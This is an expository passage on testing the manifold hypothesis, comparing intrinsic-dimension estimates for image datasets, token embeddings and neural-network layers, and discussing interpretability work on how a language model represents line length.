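The mathematicians Charles Fefferman, Sanjoy Mitter and Hariharan Narayanan devised a general test in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, which the Journal of the American Mathematical Society published in 2016. They assume that the data lies in a ball of radius 1. The class G(d, V, τ) contains every d-dimensional manifold in that ball that is twice continuously differentiable, has no edges, and has a volume of at most V and a reach of at least τ. The misfit between a manifold M and the data distribution P is the mean squared distance

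$$L(M,P)=\int \operatorname{dist}(x,M)^2\,dP(x)$$

The user chooses d, V, τ, a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. Given enough independent random samples, the algorithm selects one of two statements:

1. Some manifold in G(d, CV, τ/C) has a misfit of at most Cε.
2. No manifold in G(d, V/C, Cτ) has a misfit of at most ε/C.

The selected statement is true with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant C depends only on d. At least one statement is always true, because any manifold that contradicts statement 2 also satisfies statement 1. Both can be true, in which case either answer is correct.

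Suppose C is 10 and the user asks about surfaces with an area of at most 100, a reach of at least 0.01 and a misfit of at most 0.01. Statement 2 then rules out only surfaces with an area of at most 10, a reach of at least 0.1 and a misfit of at most 0.001. The algorithm may select this statement even if a surface within the user's limits exists. A refutation therefore applies to a stricter hypothesis than the one the user asked about.

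Statement 2 can also be true regardless of the data. This happens when Cτ exceeds 1, because no closed manifold in the ball has a reach greater than 1. At its farthest point from the centre, such a manifold bends at least as sharply as the ball's surface. The paper proves that C exists but does not give its value, so a user cannot tell how small τ has to be to avoid this.

### How the algorithm works

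The algorithm searches the whole class, up to a certain precision:

1. It draws enough samples that, for every manifold in the class at once, the misfit to the sample is close to the misfit to the distribution.
2. It reduces the number of coordinates. A flat space with about twice as many dimensions as there are samples contains a manifold that fits nearly as well as the best one, so the algorithm ignores all other directions.
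3. It lists rough candidates. Each is a set of short cylinders on a fine grid, whose flat d-dimensional cross-sections line up to form a crude manifold. Blending the squared distances to these cross-sections gives a smooth function, which in turn defines a smooth base manifold with a roughly perpendicular disc at each point. The list is long enough that any nearly optimal manifold crosses every disc of some candidate exactly once.
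4. It improves each candidate. Within each cylinder, it finds the smooth sheet with the smallest squared distance to the samples, which is a convex optimisation problem and therefore manageable. Sliding the base manifold along its discs joins the sheets into one manifold.
5. It selects statement 1 if some candidate fits well enough, and statement 2 otherwise.

Most of the cost comes from the length of the list in step 3. For n samples, the number of arithmetic operations is at most

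$$\exp\left(C\,\frac{V}{\tau^d}\,n\,\ln\frac{1}{\tau}\right)$$

### How many samples the test needs

The required number of samples does not depend on the number of pixels. Narayanan and Mitter, in *Sample complexity of testing the manifold hypothesis*, had already proved this in 2010. They showed that the manifold that best fits the sample is within ε of the best possible misfit, with probability above 1 − δ, if the number of samples is at least

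$$C\left[\frac{U}{\varepsilon^2}\min\left(U,\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log^4\frac{U}{\varepsilon}\right)+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right],\qquad U=V\left(\frac{C\,d}{\min(\varepsilon,\tau)}\right)^{d}$$

Here U bounds the number of small balls needed to cover the manifold. A data point is about as far from the manifold as it is from the nearest ball's centre, so fitting a manifold reduces to placing U points well. Narayanan and Mitter then projected the data and the centres onto a random flat space whose dimension depends on the number of points and the desired accuracy, but not on D. This projection nearly preserves the quantities that determine the fit.

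The 2016 paper improved the bound by using larger balls, which suffice because a smooth manifold is nearly flat at short distances. The table compares the two bounds for a volume of 1, a reach of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.1 from the manifold. The table sets all unspecified constants to one, so only its orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| | d = 2 | d = 20 |
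|---|---|---|
| Covering balls, U | 40,000 | 10^66 |
| Samples, 2010 bound | 2 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^82 |
| Samples, 2016 bound | 2 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Operations, 2016 algorithm | 10^(2 × 10^13) | 10^(3 × 10^61) |

The smallest of these samples is about three million times as large as MNIST's training set. Even for a surface, the bound on the number of operations has 20 trillion digits, so no amount of data would make this algorithm usable.

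These sample sizes are sufficient, but they may not be necessary. Narayanan and Mitter proved a lower bound that grows exponentially with d. In their worst case, the data lies on a random selection of small, widely separated spheres, and an algorithm cannot guess the locations of spheres it has no samples from. But the proof uses a separate coordinate for every possible sphere, so for images of 784 pixels it cannot show that more than 784 samples are necessary. The bound is also for finding a good manifold, and deciding whether one exists might take fewer samples.

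Narayanan and Mitter's algorithm for curves of limited length is simpler and needs no limit on the reach. It solves a convex problem for every order in which a curve could visit the samples, and 20 samples have 2.4 × 10^18 orders.

### Polynomial equations instead of volume and reach

A limit on the reach excludes crossings and corners, which real data may well have. *Testing the variety hypothesis* (Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces manifolds with varieties, which are the solution sets of polynomial equations. The equation xy = 0, for example, describes two crossing lines. The paper limits the degree of the polynomials instead of the volume and reach. This restricts folding, because a straight line crosses a plane curve of degree q at most q times unless the line is part of the curve.

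The two outcomes of Lerario and colleagues' test are closer together than those of the manifold test. Either some variety of degree at most 2q has a misfit below 3ε/2, or every variety of degree at most q has a misfit above ε/2. The number of samples also grows more slowly as the tolerance shrinks. For 20-dimensional sets, halving the tolerance can multiply the 2010 bound by about 17 million but multiplies the new one by little more than four. However, the constants now depend on the ambient dimension in a way that Lerario and colleagues do not make explicit. They prove that an algorithm exists but do not construct one.

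The dependence on the ambient dimension matters for images. A quadratic polynomial in 784 variables has 308,505 coefficients. Requiring it to be zero at 60,000 points imposes 60,000 linear conditions on those coefficients, so at least 248,505 independent quadratics are zero at every point. Unless the points are specially arranged, 783 of these quadratics define a curve through all of them. A sample the size of MNIST therefore normally can't refute the variety hypothesis, even for dimension one and degree two.

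*Testing algebraic complete intersections* (Tamai, 2026) returns to smooth manifolds but still defines them with polynomials. A complete intersection of dimension d in D coordinates is the solution set of exactly D − d polynomial equations whose gradients are linearly independent at every solution. Tamai also limits the condition number, which is large when a small change to the equations would create a crossing or another singular point. This limit serves the same purpose as the lower limit on reach.

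Unlike the 2025 paper, Tamai's paper gives an explicit algorithm, which returns a candidate manifold whenever it reports that one exists. Computing the distance from a data point to a solution set is hard, so the algorithm minimises the squared values of the polynomials at the data points. Tamai proves that the squared distance is at most a constant times this quantity away from the edge of the ball.

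For polynomials of degree q, the bound on the number of samples grows as D^(q+1), which is roughly the number of coefficients in the system. For quadratics and 784 pixels, that is about 480 million, which must then be multiplied by a factor of at least 1/ε². This is far below the table's numbers for 20-dimensional manifolds, but it applies only to data near the solutions of a few hundred well-behaved quadratic equations, and nobody has shown that photographs meet this condition.

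### A practical substitute

Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, gave up such guarantees for a procedure that runs on an ordinary computer. It allows several manifolds of different dimensions, which may intersect. At each point, it uses lPCA in neighbourhoods of several sizes to count the components needed to explain a target share of the variance, such as 95%, and takes the smallest count as the local dimension. It then groups the points by dimension, repeatedly cuts the space into smaller boxes, and fits a flat piece to the points in each box.

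To judge the fit, it builds the pieces from part of the data and measures the squared distances from the remaining points to those pieces. Repeating this with different random splits shows how much the misfit normally varies. A proposed set of manifolds fails if its misfit falls outside the 95% range.

Medina and colleagues tried the procedure on 2,708 points from a sphere with a line through it. It assigned most points on the sphere to dimension two, but then fitted the sphere with only two flat pieces, one for each half. They also tried it on about 87,000 points from a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge, where it gave dimension one for the cables, two for the road surface and three where the main cables meet the towers.

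Failing this test refutes only the proposed set of manifolds, since a different set might still fit. The procedure also doesn't limit the number of flat pieces or require them to join, so small enough pieces could fit almost any data. Medina and colleagues chose the neighbourhood sizes by trial and error. They used two data sets, both dense and three-dimensional, and left open how the method would perform on sparse, high-dimensional data such as collections of images.

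## What dimension do real images and text appear to have?

Published estimates of the dimension of MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, range from 7 to 706. The table also covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of colour photographs with 3,072 and 150,528 numbers per image, respectively.

| Estimator | Settings | Source | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
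| MLE | k = 3 | Pope and colleagues | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| MLE | k = 5 | Pope and colleagues | 11 | 21 | 38 |
| MLE | k = 10 | Pope and colleagues | 12 | 25 | 43 |
| MLE | k = 20 | Pope and colleagues | 13 | 26 | 43 |
| MLE | k = 5 | Stanczuk and colleagues | 14.1 | – | – |
| MLE | k = 20 | Stanczuk and colleagues | 13.3 | – | – |
| TwoNN | 2 neighbours | Pope and colleagues | 15 | 11 | – |
| GeoMLE | k = 20 to 55 | Pope and colleagues | 25 | 96 | – |
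| Graph distances | 10,000 images | Pope and colleagues | 7 | 7 | – |
| lPCA | – | Stanczuk and colleagues | 38 | – | – |
| Probabilistic PCA | – | Stanczuk and colleagues | 706 | – | – |
| Diffusion, normal directions | 3,136 noisy copies per image | Stanczuk and colleagues | 152 | – | – |

The graph-distance method measures the shortest routes through a network of neighbouring images and compares them with distances on spheres of known dimension. Probabilistic PCA fits a single flat space to the whole collection, so its estimate of 706 is roughly the number of dimensions that the digits span. A low-dimensional surface can span hundreds of dimensions, and probabilistic PCA returned 98 for a one-dimensional curve winding through 100 coordinates.

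The MLE results agree with each other better than they appear to in the table. Pope and colleagues probably corrected the estimator twice, as they seem to have done for the generated basenji images, which would explain why their estimates rise with k. Multiplying their estimates by (k − 1)/(k − 2) removes the extra correction and gives 13.5 to 14.7 for MNIST at all four values of k, close to the values Stanczuk and colleagues found. The same step gives 26 to 28 for CIFAR-10 and 45 to 52 for ImageNet.

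Other estimators disagree even on which collection has the higher dimension, with the MLE ranking CIFAR-10 above MNIST and TwoNN ranking it below. Pope and colleagues preferred the MLE partly because TwoNN's ranking contradicted intuition. That is a weak reason, because nobody knows the true ranking, and choosing an estimator for its plausible results makes those results less informative.

The estimates also depend on how the images are selected and resized. When Pope and colleagues shrank images from pairs of ImageNet classes to 32 by 32 pixels, the estimates fell to between 15 and 22. The smaller images have less detail, and two classes have less variety than a thousand.

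### A single digit, faces and speech

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux applied their eight estimators to three smaller collections: the 698 artificial faces from the Isomap study, 6,742 images of the digit 1 from MNIST, and the 6,240 ISOLET recordings of people saying letters of the alphabet, each represented by 616 frequency measurements. They used their stability rule to choose the neighbourhood sizes. The table shows five of the eight estimators.

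| Data | MLE | TwoNN | lPCA | CA-PCA | DANCo (quoted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 4.3 | 3.5 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 4.0 |
| Digit 1 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 15.4 | 84.7 | 10.0 |
| Spoken letters | 14.3 | 9.1 | 34.4 | 54.2 | 19.0 |

The DANCo figures are quoted from earlier papers. In Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's own runs, DANCo's estimate was often close to the number of coordinates. They judge the quoted figures to be the best overall because these fall within the expected ranges of 8 to 11 for the digit and 16 to 22 for the letters. But those ranges are also estimates, so agreement with them is not independent evidence of accuracy.

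Only the face images have a known dimension, which is three. TwoNN came closest, while CA-PCA's estimate was more than eight times too high, although it had been one of the best methods on synthetic manifolds. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that when data has far more coordinates than dimensions, many small eigenvalues add up and distort the estimates from both PCA methods. CA-PCA's estimate of 84.7 for the digit 1 therefore deserves little weight.

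### Why diffusion models give higher estimates

Stanczuk and colleagues used a diffusion model to estimate 66 dimensions for the same digit 1. Their estimates for the other digits ranged from 100 for the 7s to 152 for the 9s. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) followed their approach closely and found 66 to 120 dimensions across the ten classes.

Part of the gap between 14 and 152 comes from how the two methods summarise their results. The MLE averages over all images. Stanczuk and colleagues took the highest estimate among the images they examined for each digit, because this had worked best on artificial data. The 152 in the table is the highest for any digit.

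The methods also work at very different scales. The lowest noise level of the MNIST diffusion model was 0.009 per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise of that size moves a 784-pixel image a distance of about 0.25. Two digits that differ from black to white in only 25 pixels are 5 apart. A diffusion model can therefore detect slight variations in shading that barely affect the distances between neighbouring images. Both estimates could be reasonable at their own scale.

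Stanczuk and colleagues think the higher figure is closer to the truth. In a separate experiment, they trained autoencoders with narrow layers of different widths and measured how well each reconstructed the digits. The error was still falling steeply at widths of 14 and 38, and levelled off around 152. So 14 values are too few for these networks, but a network can need more values than the manifold has dimensions. For example, a sphere's surface is two-dimensional, but an autoencoder needs at least three values to represent it, because any continuous map from the surface to pairs of numbers gives the same pair to at least two points. A d-dimensional manifold can need as many as 2d values, even with a perfect network.

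*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the method to astronomical images and says that the MLE has been shown to severely underestimate the dimension of image data sets. That is true of artificial images with 100 known parameters, but no true value is available for real images. The method based on normal directions has also produced huge overestimates in later tests, so its estimates for real images may be far from the truth too.

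The choice of noise level can determine the estimated dimension. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) estimates dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to a noisy image changes the denoised image. It compared noise levels on CIFAR-10 and three collections of human and animal faces, and used the level that gave the lowest count, which favours low estimates. Tempczyk and colleagues tested LIDL, a method that uses normalising flows, on Fashion-MNIST with brightness scaled to a range of 1. When the noise exceeded 0.1, LIDL assigned a dimension near zero to a group of dark clothes because the noise was larger than the variation among them. At better settings, LIDL gave visually complex images higher estimates than simple ones.

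### What survives the disagreement

The estimates disagree too much to support any particular dimension. For MNIST, the local methods alone range from about 14 to 152, and for CIFAR-10, the neighbour methods range from 11 to 96. However, the estimates are far below the number of pixels, except for those from probabilistic PCA and some runs of DANCo.

A neighbour method might give a low estimate just because there are too few images, but Pope and colleagues' noise experiment suggests this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the estimate for CIFAR-10 and its 3,072 pixel dimensions. With k = 5, the MLE gave 21 for the original images and 197 after they added strong independent noise in 2,560 directions. If the original images varied that strongly and independently in most of their 3,072 directions, their estimate should have been much higher than 21. However, noise in 256 directions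 raised the estimate only to 28, so the true dimension of CIFAR-10 could well be over a hundred.

*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* adds a little evidence from image size. For some data sets, shrinking the images reduced the number of pixels faster than the estimated dimension, as one would expect if most of the extra pixels in a larger image repeat information from their neighbours.

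However, data that fill the whole space can also give a low estimate. One example is a Gaussian cloud in 3,072 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 points, the number of points within a distance r of a typical point grows only as about r^22 when r is near the distance to its nearest neighbour. A neighbour method would therefore give a dimension in the low twenties, not far from the MLE's result for CIFAR-10. The estimates support the claim that a small number of directions dominate the differences between similar photographs, but they do not establish that the remaining directions are absent.

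### One manifold, several, or pieces joined together

Brown and colleagues tested using one generator per image class, and the results supported the idea that the data lie on separate pieces for three of five data sets, but not for CIFAR-100. Splitting CIFAR-100 into automatically detected clusters instead of classes improved the score from 145.0 to 134.3, so it may also consist of separate pieces that don't match its hundred labels. On the house numbers, using clusters gave no improvement over a single network.

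Several separate manifolds of the same dimension still count as one manifold, so data in separate pieces contradict the usual manifold hypothesis only if the pieces differ in dimension. Brown and colleagues therefore applied the MLE to each class separately in six data sets. The estimates varied widely between classes in every data set except the house numbers, and the pattern was mostly the same for different values of k. Repeating the estimates on random subsets showed that chance did not explain the variation.

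Besides chance, the MLE's error could also explain the differences between classes, because it depends on curvature, density and how evenly the data spreads, all of which can differ between classes of equal dimension. The best evidence for a real difference is that two unrelated methods, the MLE and the diffusion estimates, both give their lowest values for the 1s. The MLE gives 9 for the 1s and about 14 for MNIST as a whole. However, the two methods' values differ by a factor of seven.

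Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that image data form a CW complex, a shape made by gluing together points, curves, sheets and pieces of higher dimension. Dimension would then vary from point to point, even within one connected part of the data. In portraits, for example, the direction of gaze could add two dimensions to the set of possible pictures while the eyes are open, but none when they are shut. The pictures with closed eyes would form a piece of lower dimension, attached to the rest because eyes can close gradually. Wang and Wang support their hypothesis with pictures of random geometric objects and a test on natural images. If they are right, even giving each class its own dimension is too simple.

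### Small patches of photographs

The most direct geometric evidence comes from patches of three by three pixels. In a 2008 study, Carlsson and colleagues took high-contrast patches from natural photographs, subtracted each patch's average brightness, and rescaled the patches to the same contrast. These two steps remove two of the nine dimensions and leave every patch on a seven-dimensional sphere. The researchers then kept only the patches in dense regions and used persistent homology to look for loops and other features.

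The densest patches formed three intersecting circles. All three lie on a larger surface of patches whose brightness at position (x, y) follows the formula

$$\alpha\,(ax+by)^2+\beta\,(ax+by),\qquad a^2+b^2=1,\quad \alpha^2+\beta^2=1$$

up to the adjustments for brightness and contrast. One angle fixes a and b, the direction in which the brightness changes. A second angle fixes α and β, which control whether the patch looks like a stripe (α large) or an edge between light and dark (β large). Two angles would normally describe a torus. Here, however, reversing the signs of a, b and β gives the same patch, and identifying these pairs of points turns the torus into a Klein bottle. This is a closed surface that has only one side and cannot fit into ordinary space without passing through itself.

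This finding is more specific than a dimension estimate, because it gives the shape of the surface and the meaning of its two coordinates. But it covers only the dense part of the high-contrast patches, and restoring brightness and contrast raises the dimension from two to four out of nine. A picture of 63 by 63 pixels divides into 441 patches of this size. If each patch varied independently in four ways, the set of such pictures would have 1,764 dimensions. The dimension of whole photographs therefore depends on how strongly distant patches constrain each other, which cannot be determined from individual patches.

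### Text has no dimension before embedding

A photograph is already a list of numbers, but measuring distances between pieces of text requires choosing an embedding, a rule that turns them into points. Language models split text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and learn a list of numbers for each token during training. Any dimension measured on these points therefore depends on the model as well as the language.

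In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the embeddings of four open models released between 2019 and 2023. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within distance r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. The slope estimates the dimension. On a manifold, the slope should stay constant at distances below the reach, so they rejected the hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly.

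Robinson and colleagues also tested a weaker hypothesis, in which the points form a fibre bundle. This allows for noise around a manifold. A thick rope, as a rough example, looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from a distance. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as r grows but cannot rise, so they rejected the hypothesis only where the slope rose. They tested small and larger distances separately.

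| Model | Tokens | Coordinates | Median dimension (small / larger r) | Manifold rejections | Fibre-bundle rejections (small / larger r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 768 | 389 / 14 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 4,096 / 11 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 48 / 6 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 4,096 | 108 / 5 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

Llemma and Mistral use the same tokens and the same number of coordinates, but at small distances Llemma's median dimension is 4,096 and Mistral's is 48. The difference must therefore come from the models, not the language. A slope of 4,096 means that the number of tokens within a given distance doubles when that distance grows by 0.017%. This happens when a token's neighbours are all almost equally far away, and the slope is then hardly a useful count of the ways tokens vary.

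The rejections of the manifold hypothesis are highly significant, with the smallest p-value for each model below one in a million after correction for multiple testing. The rejections affect only about one token in a thousand, mostly word fragments and tokens that begin words, but one exception is enough to refute the claim that all tokens lie on a smooth manifold with the assumed reach. The weaker hypothesis was rejected much less often, with no rejections for Pythia and at most 19 for any model. Robinson and colleagues stress that a failure to reject is not evidence that a manifold exists.

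The hypothesis that the test rejects depends on the assumed reach, which Robinson and colleagues chose by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, a sharply bent manifold could produce the same changes in slope. Uneven density could also produce them, even on a flat manifold. The theorem behind the test guarantees a constant slope only at very small distances, and a finite vocabulary has few or no tokens that close together. The researchers also predict that prompts containing the irregular tokens will lead to unstable responses, but they leave the experiments to future work.

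Schulte and Rügamer argue, without measuring anything, that a model's tokens have dimension zero because there are finitely many of them. The pointwise dimension at a token is the limit of the logarithm of the probability in a ball around it, divided by log r, as the radius r shrinks. A small enough ball contains only that token, so if the token has a probability of 0.001, the probability in the ball stays at 0.001. The ratio is 1 at r = 0.001 and 0.1 at r = 10^−30, and its limit is zero. The argument also covers the model's later layers. Finite sequences of tokens form a countable set, and a continuous function maps a countable set to a countable set, which also has dimension zero.

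They hold that the argument applies to tokens but not to images. Both tokens and stored images form finite sets, but stored images are rounded records of light, which varies continuously, while tokens are not rounded versions of anything. One can therefore reasonably ask what dimension image data has before rounding.

The exact dimension for text is therefore zero, which gives no information about any particular model. The points may still lie close to a low-dimensional surface at distances larger than the gaps between them. There may be plenty of points to trace out such a surface. GPT2 can read 1,024 tokens at once, which allows about 10^4,814 different inputs of that length, each with its own position in the later layers unless two coincide. An estimate of 14 or 389 can still describe how the points are arranged at a stated scale, but not their dimension in the limit of small distances.

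## Does estimated dimension describe a network's layers correctly?

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called its activations. If researchers pass 500 photographs through a network and record the activations at one layer, they get 500 points, whose dimension they can estimate as they would for any other data. Repeating this at every layer shows how the estimated dimension changes with depth. In most networks researchers have measured, the estimate rises in the early layers and falls later.

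### Profiles of image classifiers and language models

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used 500 images from each of the seven largest categories and averaged the seven estimates. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimate peaked at about 100 to 120, between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network, and then declined.

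They also measured the last hidden layer on about 2,000 training images from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, and networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on new images. The correlation between the estimate and the error rate was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 within the five ResNets. In an untrained network, the estimate stayed flat across the layers. In a network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, which can memorise but not generalise, the estimate grew in the later layers. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that networks which generalise compress their data onto curved surfaces of low dimension. However, the correlation doesn't show the direction of cause. A more accurate network probably groups images of the same class more tightly, which could lower the estimate by itself.

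Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found a similar hump in five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, 2024). They sampled passages of 20 tokens and recorded the activations at the last token, the only one whose activations can depend on the whole passage. They estimated dimension with GRIDE, usually by comparing the distances from each point to its 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours. The estimates were in the tens, although the activations had 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, the hump began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20.

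They interpret the hump as a phase of abstraction. Within it, small classifiers trained on the activations were at or near their best at detecting swapped words or implausible sentences, but they became worse at recovering the length of the passage. The estimates stayed low throughout when the text was shuffled, and the hump grew during training in Pythia. Models whose hump began in an earlier layer also predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This is weak evidence because the correlation was computed from 15 combinations of five models and three text collections.

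One study links good performance to a low estimate in the last hidden layer of image classifiers, and the other links it to an early and perhaps high peak in language models. Cheng and colleagues leave open how to reconcile these opposite findings.

### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer object that the early rise cannot be a rise in dimension. Their argument starts from Lipschitz maps. A map f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for all points x and y,

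$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|$$

A map is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, no two points end up more than L times as far apart as they started. The layers of nearly all networks have this property. Pooling, normalisation and adding a layer's input to its output are also Lipschitz, as is any chain of such steps. This is why the set of images BigGAN generates cannot have more dimensions than the network has free inputs.

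Self-attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different tokens, is an exception. Its stretch is limited only if its inputs are bounded. The five language models that Cheng and colleagues studied meet this condition because they normalise their activations before each attention step, which bounds the inputs.

The remaining step is to show that f cannot raise the pointwise dimension. All points within r of x land within Lr of f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around f(x) contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. Suppose the input is two-dimensional, with probability r² in a small ball of radius r, and the output is three-dimensional, with probability r³. If L = 10, the output ball contains (10r)³ = 1,000r³, which is less than the required r² when r is below 0.001. The same contradiction arises for any L and any rise in dimension once r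 is small enough.

A consistent bias cannot explain why the estimates rise, because an estimator that was always 30% too low would still have to give estimates that fall or stay level from layer to layer. Assuming a union of manifolds does not explain the rise either, since the argument applies at each point separately, and Schulte and Rügamer found rising estimates even within single ImageNet categories. They conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension. For language models, the theorem is not needed, because with a finite vocabulary the exact dimension is zero at every layer.

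### What the estimates might follow instead

Schulte and Rügamer investigated what drives the profiles by passing 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They averaged GRIDE estimates at six scales, from neighbours 1 and 2 up to neighbours 32 and 64. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

The number of coordinates cannot be the cause, as it is 4,096 at every layer. The angles between the activations of different prompts also hardly changed on average, but the activations grew longer from layer to layer and moved apart. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards one. If the median distances to the first two neighbours are 10 and 11, adding 10 to both lowers the ratio from 1.10 to 1.05 and raises a TwoNN-type estimate from about 7 to 14.

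Longer activations are not enough to explain this, because scaling all distances equally leaves their ratios unchanged. The shape of the point cloud has to change too, so Schulte and Rügamer measured how evenly its variance is spread over perpendicular directions. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total variance, the von Neumann entropy is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy is zero if all the variance lies in one direction, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if ten directions share it equally. In the three language models, three vision transformers and four convolutional networks, the entropy rose and fell across the layers much as the dimension estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the dimension profiles reflect how variance spreads over linear directions and then concentrates again.

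This may well explain the shape of the profiles, but it cannot fully explain their height. Ansuini and colleagues had generated Gaussian points with the same covariances as the activations in the last hidden layer of VGG-16. The two sets have the same entropy, which depends only on the covariances, but TwoNN estimated very different dimensions for them. Its estimate for the real activations was about 18 at every sample size, while its estimate for the Gaussian points was far higher and kept growing with the sample size. Ansuini and colleagues attributed the difference to curvature, although clustering or uneven density might also produce it.

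In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) also found that the two kinds of measurement gave different results. In Pythia models of increasing width, the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the number of coordinates, while TwoNN's estimate levelled off in the tens. This is weaker evidence against the entropy reading, because reaching 99% requires many directions that barely affect the entropy. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, reaching 99% takes 61 directions, but the entropy is the same as for about five directions with equal variance.

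### Distances at which the theorem has no force

The theorem concerns the limit of zero distance, but estimators always use nonzero distances. In the example with L = 10, the contradiction appears only at distances below 0.001. Five such successive layers can stretch distances by a factor of 100,000, and the contradiction then appears only below 10^−15. A sample from a two-dimensional surface of ordinary size would need about 10^30 points for neighbours to be that close. At any distance a real sample can resolve, the output can therefore look higher-dimensional than the input without contradicting the theorem.

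A layer can raise the estimated dimension just by stretching a thin direction. Neighbour methods assign dimension one to 2,500 points on a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. If a layer multiplies the width by 10,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to two, although the true dimension was two all along. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* had already attributed the rise to finite samples and a single stretched coordinate in 2023.

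Ansuini and colleagues demonstrated the effect by adding a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same for all its pixels. This gives the images an extra way to vary, so their true dimension cannot have fallen, yet TwoNN's estimate dropped from about 13 to about 3 because differences in brightness now dominated the distances between images. A small network trained on these images still classified about 98% of them correctly, and its profile had a hump that was absent for the original images. The estimate probably rose from its misleadingly low value at the input because the early layers removed most of the variation in brightness, which let the other directions affect it again.

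The later fall is equally ambiguous, because the theorem allows the dimension to drop, but a layer that squeezes the square back into a strip also lowers the estimate without removing a dimension. One could test how much of a profile is due to stretching by rescaling the main directions at each layer to equal variance before estimating the dimension. If the hump disappeared, unequal variance would explain it.

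Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator should at least never give estimates that rise across layers. This is a fair requirement for a method that claims to measure the exact dimension, but it is hard to meet with a finite sample, because a method that counted the strip's width as a full dimension would also have to count noise of the same size.

### What remains of the earlier findings

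No one seems to have published a rebuttal of the objection. Huang and colleagues discuss it and accept the distinction between an estimator's behaviour and the dimension of the activations. In AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets, they found the same rise and fall in estimated dimension with TwoNN, the MLE and their own calibrated version of GRIDE. But the height of the peak depended on what they matched to reference samples. They estimated 17 to 37 dimensions for the peak layers when they matched both the mean and the concentration of the angles, and 115 to 248 when they matched only the concentration.

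The shape of the profile is therefore reproducible, but the estimated dimensions are not. The correlation between the last-layer estimate and accuracy relates two measured quantities, so no theorem about exact dimension can invalidate it. The explanation that early layers remove dominant but irrelevant variation concerns finite distances, and the brightness experiment supports it. But these estimates do not support a statement such as "this layer represents images with 100 independent variables."

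In language models, the evidence for an abstraction phase comes mainly from the classifiers and from comparisons between models. Estimated dimension can mark the layers where this phase occurs regardless of what it measures. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) likewise reports that layers with higher estimates tend to better predict people's brain responses to language. Both comparisons are worth repeating with entropy in place of estimated dimension. If entropy worked as well, the nearest-neighbour estimates would add little.

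The theorem also implies that the images have at least as many dimensions as any later layer. A trustworthy estimate of 100 at the peak would therefore mean that photographs from a single category vary in at least 100 ways, well above the 26 to 43 that Pope and colleagues published for ImageNet. Ansuini and colleagues treat their estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, which allows for dimensions this high. However, noise and bending can also push estimates up, and the estimates range from 17 to 248, so there is little reason to trust any particular value.

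### A curve inside a language model

A more direct approach is to start from a quantity a network must compute and look for the surface on which the network represents it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Tokens vary in length, so the model has to add up their lengths to calculate how many characters the current line already contains.

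Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents this count on low-dimensional curved manifolds in its activations. As the line gets longer, the activations move along the curve. Attention heads, the separate units that carry out self-attention, then twist the curves so the model can estimate how much room is left on the line.

Character counts are whole numbers, so the curve is a row of separate points, and its exact dimension is zero. The finding is that the points lie in order along a smooth path. This is a claim about finite distances, as a dimension estimate is, but it also identifies the variable, so one can test whether the model uses it. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports such a test in a small transformer trained to predict line breaks in synthetic text. A one-dimensional counting manifold emerged at the same time as accurate predictions.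 Removing the directions that contain the count had no effect early in training, but the structure's influence on the predictions grew as training went on.

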